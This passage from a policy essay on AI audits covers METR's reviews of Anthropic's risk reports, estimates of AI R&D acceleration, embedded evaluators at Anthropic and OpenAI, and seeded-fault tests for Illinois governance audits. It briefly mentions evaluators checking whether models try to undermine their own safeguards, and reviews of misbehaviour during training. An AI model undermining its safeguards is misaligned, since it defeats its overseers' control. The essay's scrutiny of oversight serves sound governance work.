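The closest existing equivalents to the Illinois audits are METR's reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. For the pilot review in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Most other outside work has been model evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, which leaves out most of what a governance auditor would check.

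In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of AI systems that automate AI research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose small sample and broad questions provided little evidence about the overall risk. This counts against the idea that outside reviewers inevitably become lenient. But METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment from developers for such work, whereas an Illinois auditor will depend on the developer for its fee.

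In November METR came closer to a compliance check with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy, and it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The two judgments are close, but a regulator deciding whether to sue would need to know which was right. A definite threshold would make that easier than a better audit method would.

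Two competent auditors could reach different conclusions if only one of them saw a developer's unreleased models. In an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed.

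METR had asked a similar question six weeks earlier, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before the model's release. METR (2026) said that this work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Comparing the two pieces of work wouldn't test re-performance or show whether two independent auditors agree, because METR did both, with different access and at different times.

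Outsiders can't properly check the November result either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean that only a second evaluator with the same access could repeat the work.

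### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the terms bar Anthropic from vetoing METR's findings and let METR publicly dispute redactions.

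OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three research laboratories (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). The terms are narrower than the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
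|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, with a team of six | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of the risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | Anthropic pays it and is already its business partner |
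| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, with a team of six for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
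| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports the business link, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports the limit on Apollo's interviews.

Most of this work is model evaluation. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which is the main job of an Illinois auditor. The assessments therefore can't confirm or refute claim 4 for governance audits.

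They do bear on claim 5. Critics who wanted Illinois to wait can point out that developers granted unusually deep access before any audit duty had begun. Supporters can reply that this followed a series of incidents and heavy political pressure, and that OpenAI's terms fell short of its chief executive's promise within about two months. Neither argument settles whether such access would last through a year with fewer incidents and less political pressure.

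Embedded evaluators could also supply some of the missing measurements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets Apollo explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. From 2028, an evaluator already embedded at a company could repeat part of the Illinois audit without months of negotiation over access, as long as it wasn't also the company's auditor.

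Time on site may limit what auditors find. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the investigators had six days in total at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They judged those agents much less reliable than human researchers. A trial with planted faults would show how much such an investigation misses, and would be easier to arrange in a four-month pilot than in a six-day visit.

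### What each side should accept in advance

Both sides could set a date, such as the end of 2031, when three rounds of Illinois reports should be available. Critics should give up claim 4 for governance audits if, by then, auditors have found at least 21 of 30 realistic seeded faults, outsiders have confirmed the repairs, and the frameworks still contain as many definite promises as before. They could still argue that the frameworks demand too little. Critics who predict lock-in should accept that they were wrong if auditors replaced failed methods by the following year and officials let them.

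Supporters should concede claim 4 if auditors find 9 or fewer, or if developers repeatedly answer adverse findings by promising less. The industry's youth is not a good defense, because the NYU Stern argument for passing the law early was that a mandate would make auditors improve. If officials have also cut back other checks after clean opinions, and those checks used to catch more than the audits do, supporters should concede claim 5 as well.

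A score between 10 and 20 out of 30 would leave claim 4 unresolved, and both sides should agree to plant more faults before arguing about it. Neither side should count three years without a catastrophe as evidence for the audits, or one scandal at a developer with a clean audit opinion as proof against them.

Developers could prevent these tests by refusing seeded faults and repeat audits. Nobody would then know the audits' detection rate, so supporters couldn't cite clean opinions as evidence that the audits work, and critics couldn't claim that the audits had failed. But developers that called the audits unproven and then refused to let anyone test them would have a weak case for repeal.
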